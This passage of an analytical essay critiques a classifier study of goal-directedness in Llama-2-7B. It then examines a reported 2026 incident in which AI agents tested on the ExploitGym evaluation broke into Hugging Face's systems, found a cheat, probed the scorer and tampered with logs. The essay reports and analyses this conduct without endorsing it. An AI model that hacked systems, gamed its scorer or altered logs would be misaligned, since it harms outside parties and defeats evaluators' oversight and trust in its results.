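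Their experiment on language models nevertheless depends on an analogy with that second distinction. They further trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every *token* (a word or part of a word) in an answer, and others on only one. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups from the models' activations. On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier rated those with feedback on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those with feedback on ten tokens and then those with feedback on every token.

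The classifier had clearly detected some trace of how the models were trained. Calling that trace goal-directedness is a much stronger claim, and nobody had shown that the models with less feedback planned further ahead or pursued anything more persistently. The paper also describes the tokens that received feedback as random, but its function for selecting them takes the last ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise models trained on the ends of answers.

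If goals have no single internal form, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, a classifier like Xu and Rivera's may not recognise systems that differ from those it was trained on. Success on a second set of problems only partly addresses this concern, since the same base model and similar training would tend to leave similar traces. The classifier also doesn't look for a stored objective or a search, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition would require. A probe like Arghal and colleagues' can be checked against something definite, such as the position of the goal, but a high score from the classifier doesn't show what the system is supposed to be aiming at.

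### The answers or the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a security evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents were instead mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

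The order of events is the main evidence for METR's reading. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents whose main aim was to get the answers would have had little reason to do this, but the scorer was the obvious thing to study for agents that already had a cheat and were unsure whether it would count.

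This makes METR's reading more likely but doesn't rule out the other, because a stolen solution might also have satisfied the scorer. The two motives could also be different steps towards the same target, such as a high score. An experimenter could give similar agents the solutions in a sealed copy of the evaluation and see whether they still took an interest in the scorer.

The investigation was also short. According to an extract from the report reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an agent's apparent reasoning was not always a reliable guide to its motive. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and they may not all have had the same motive.
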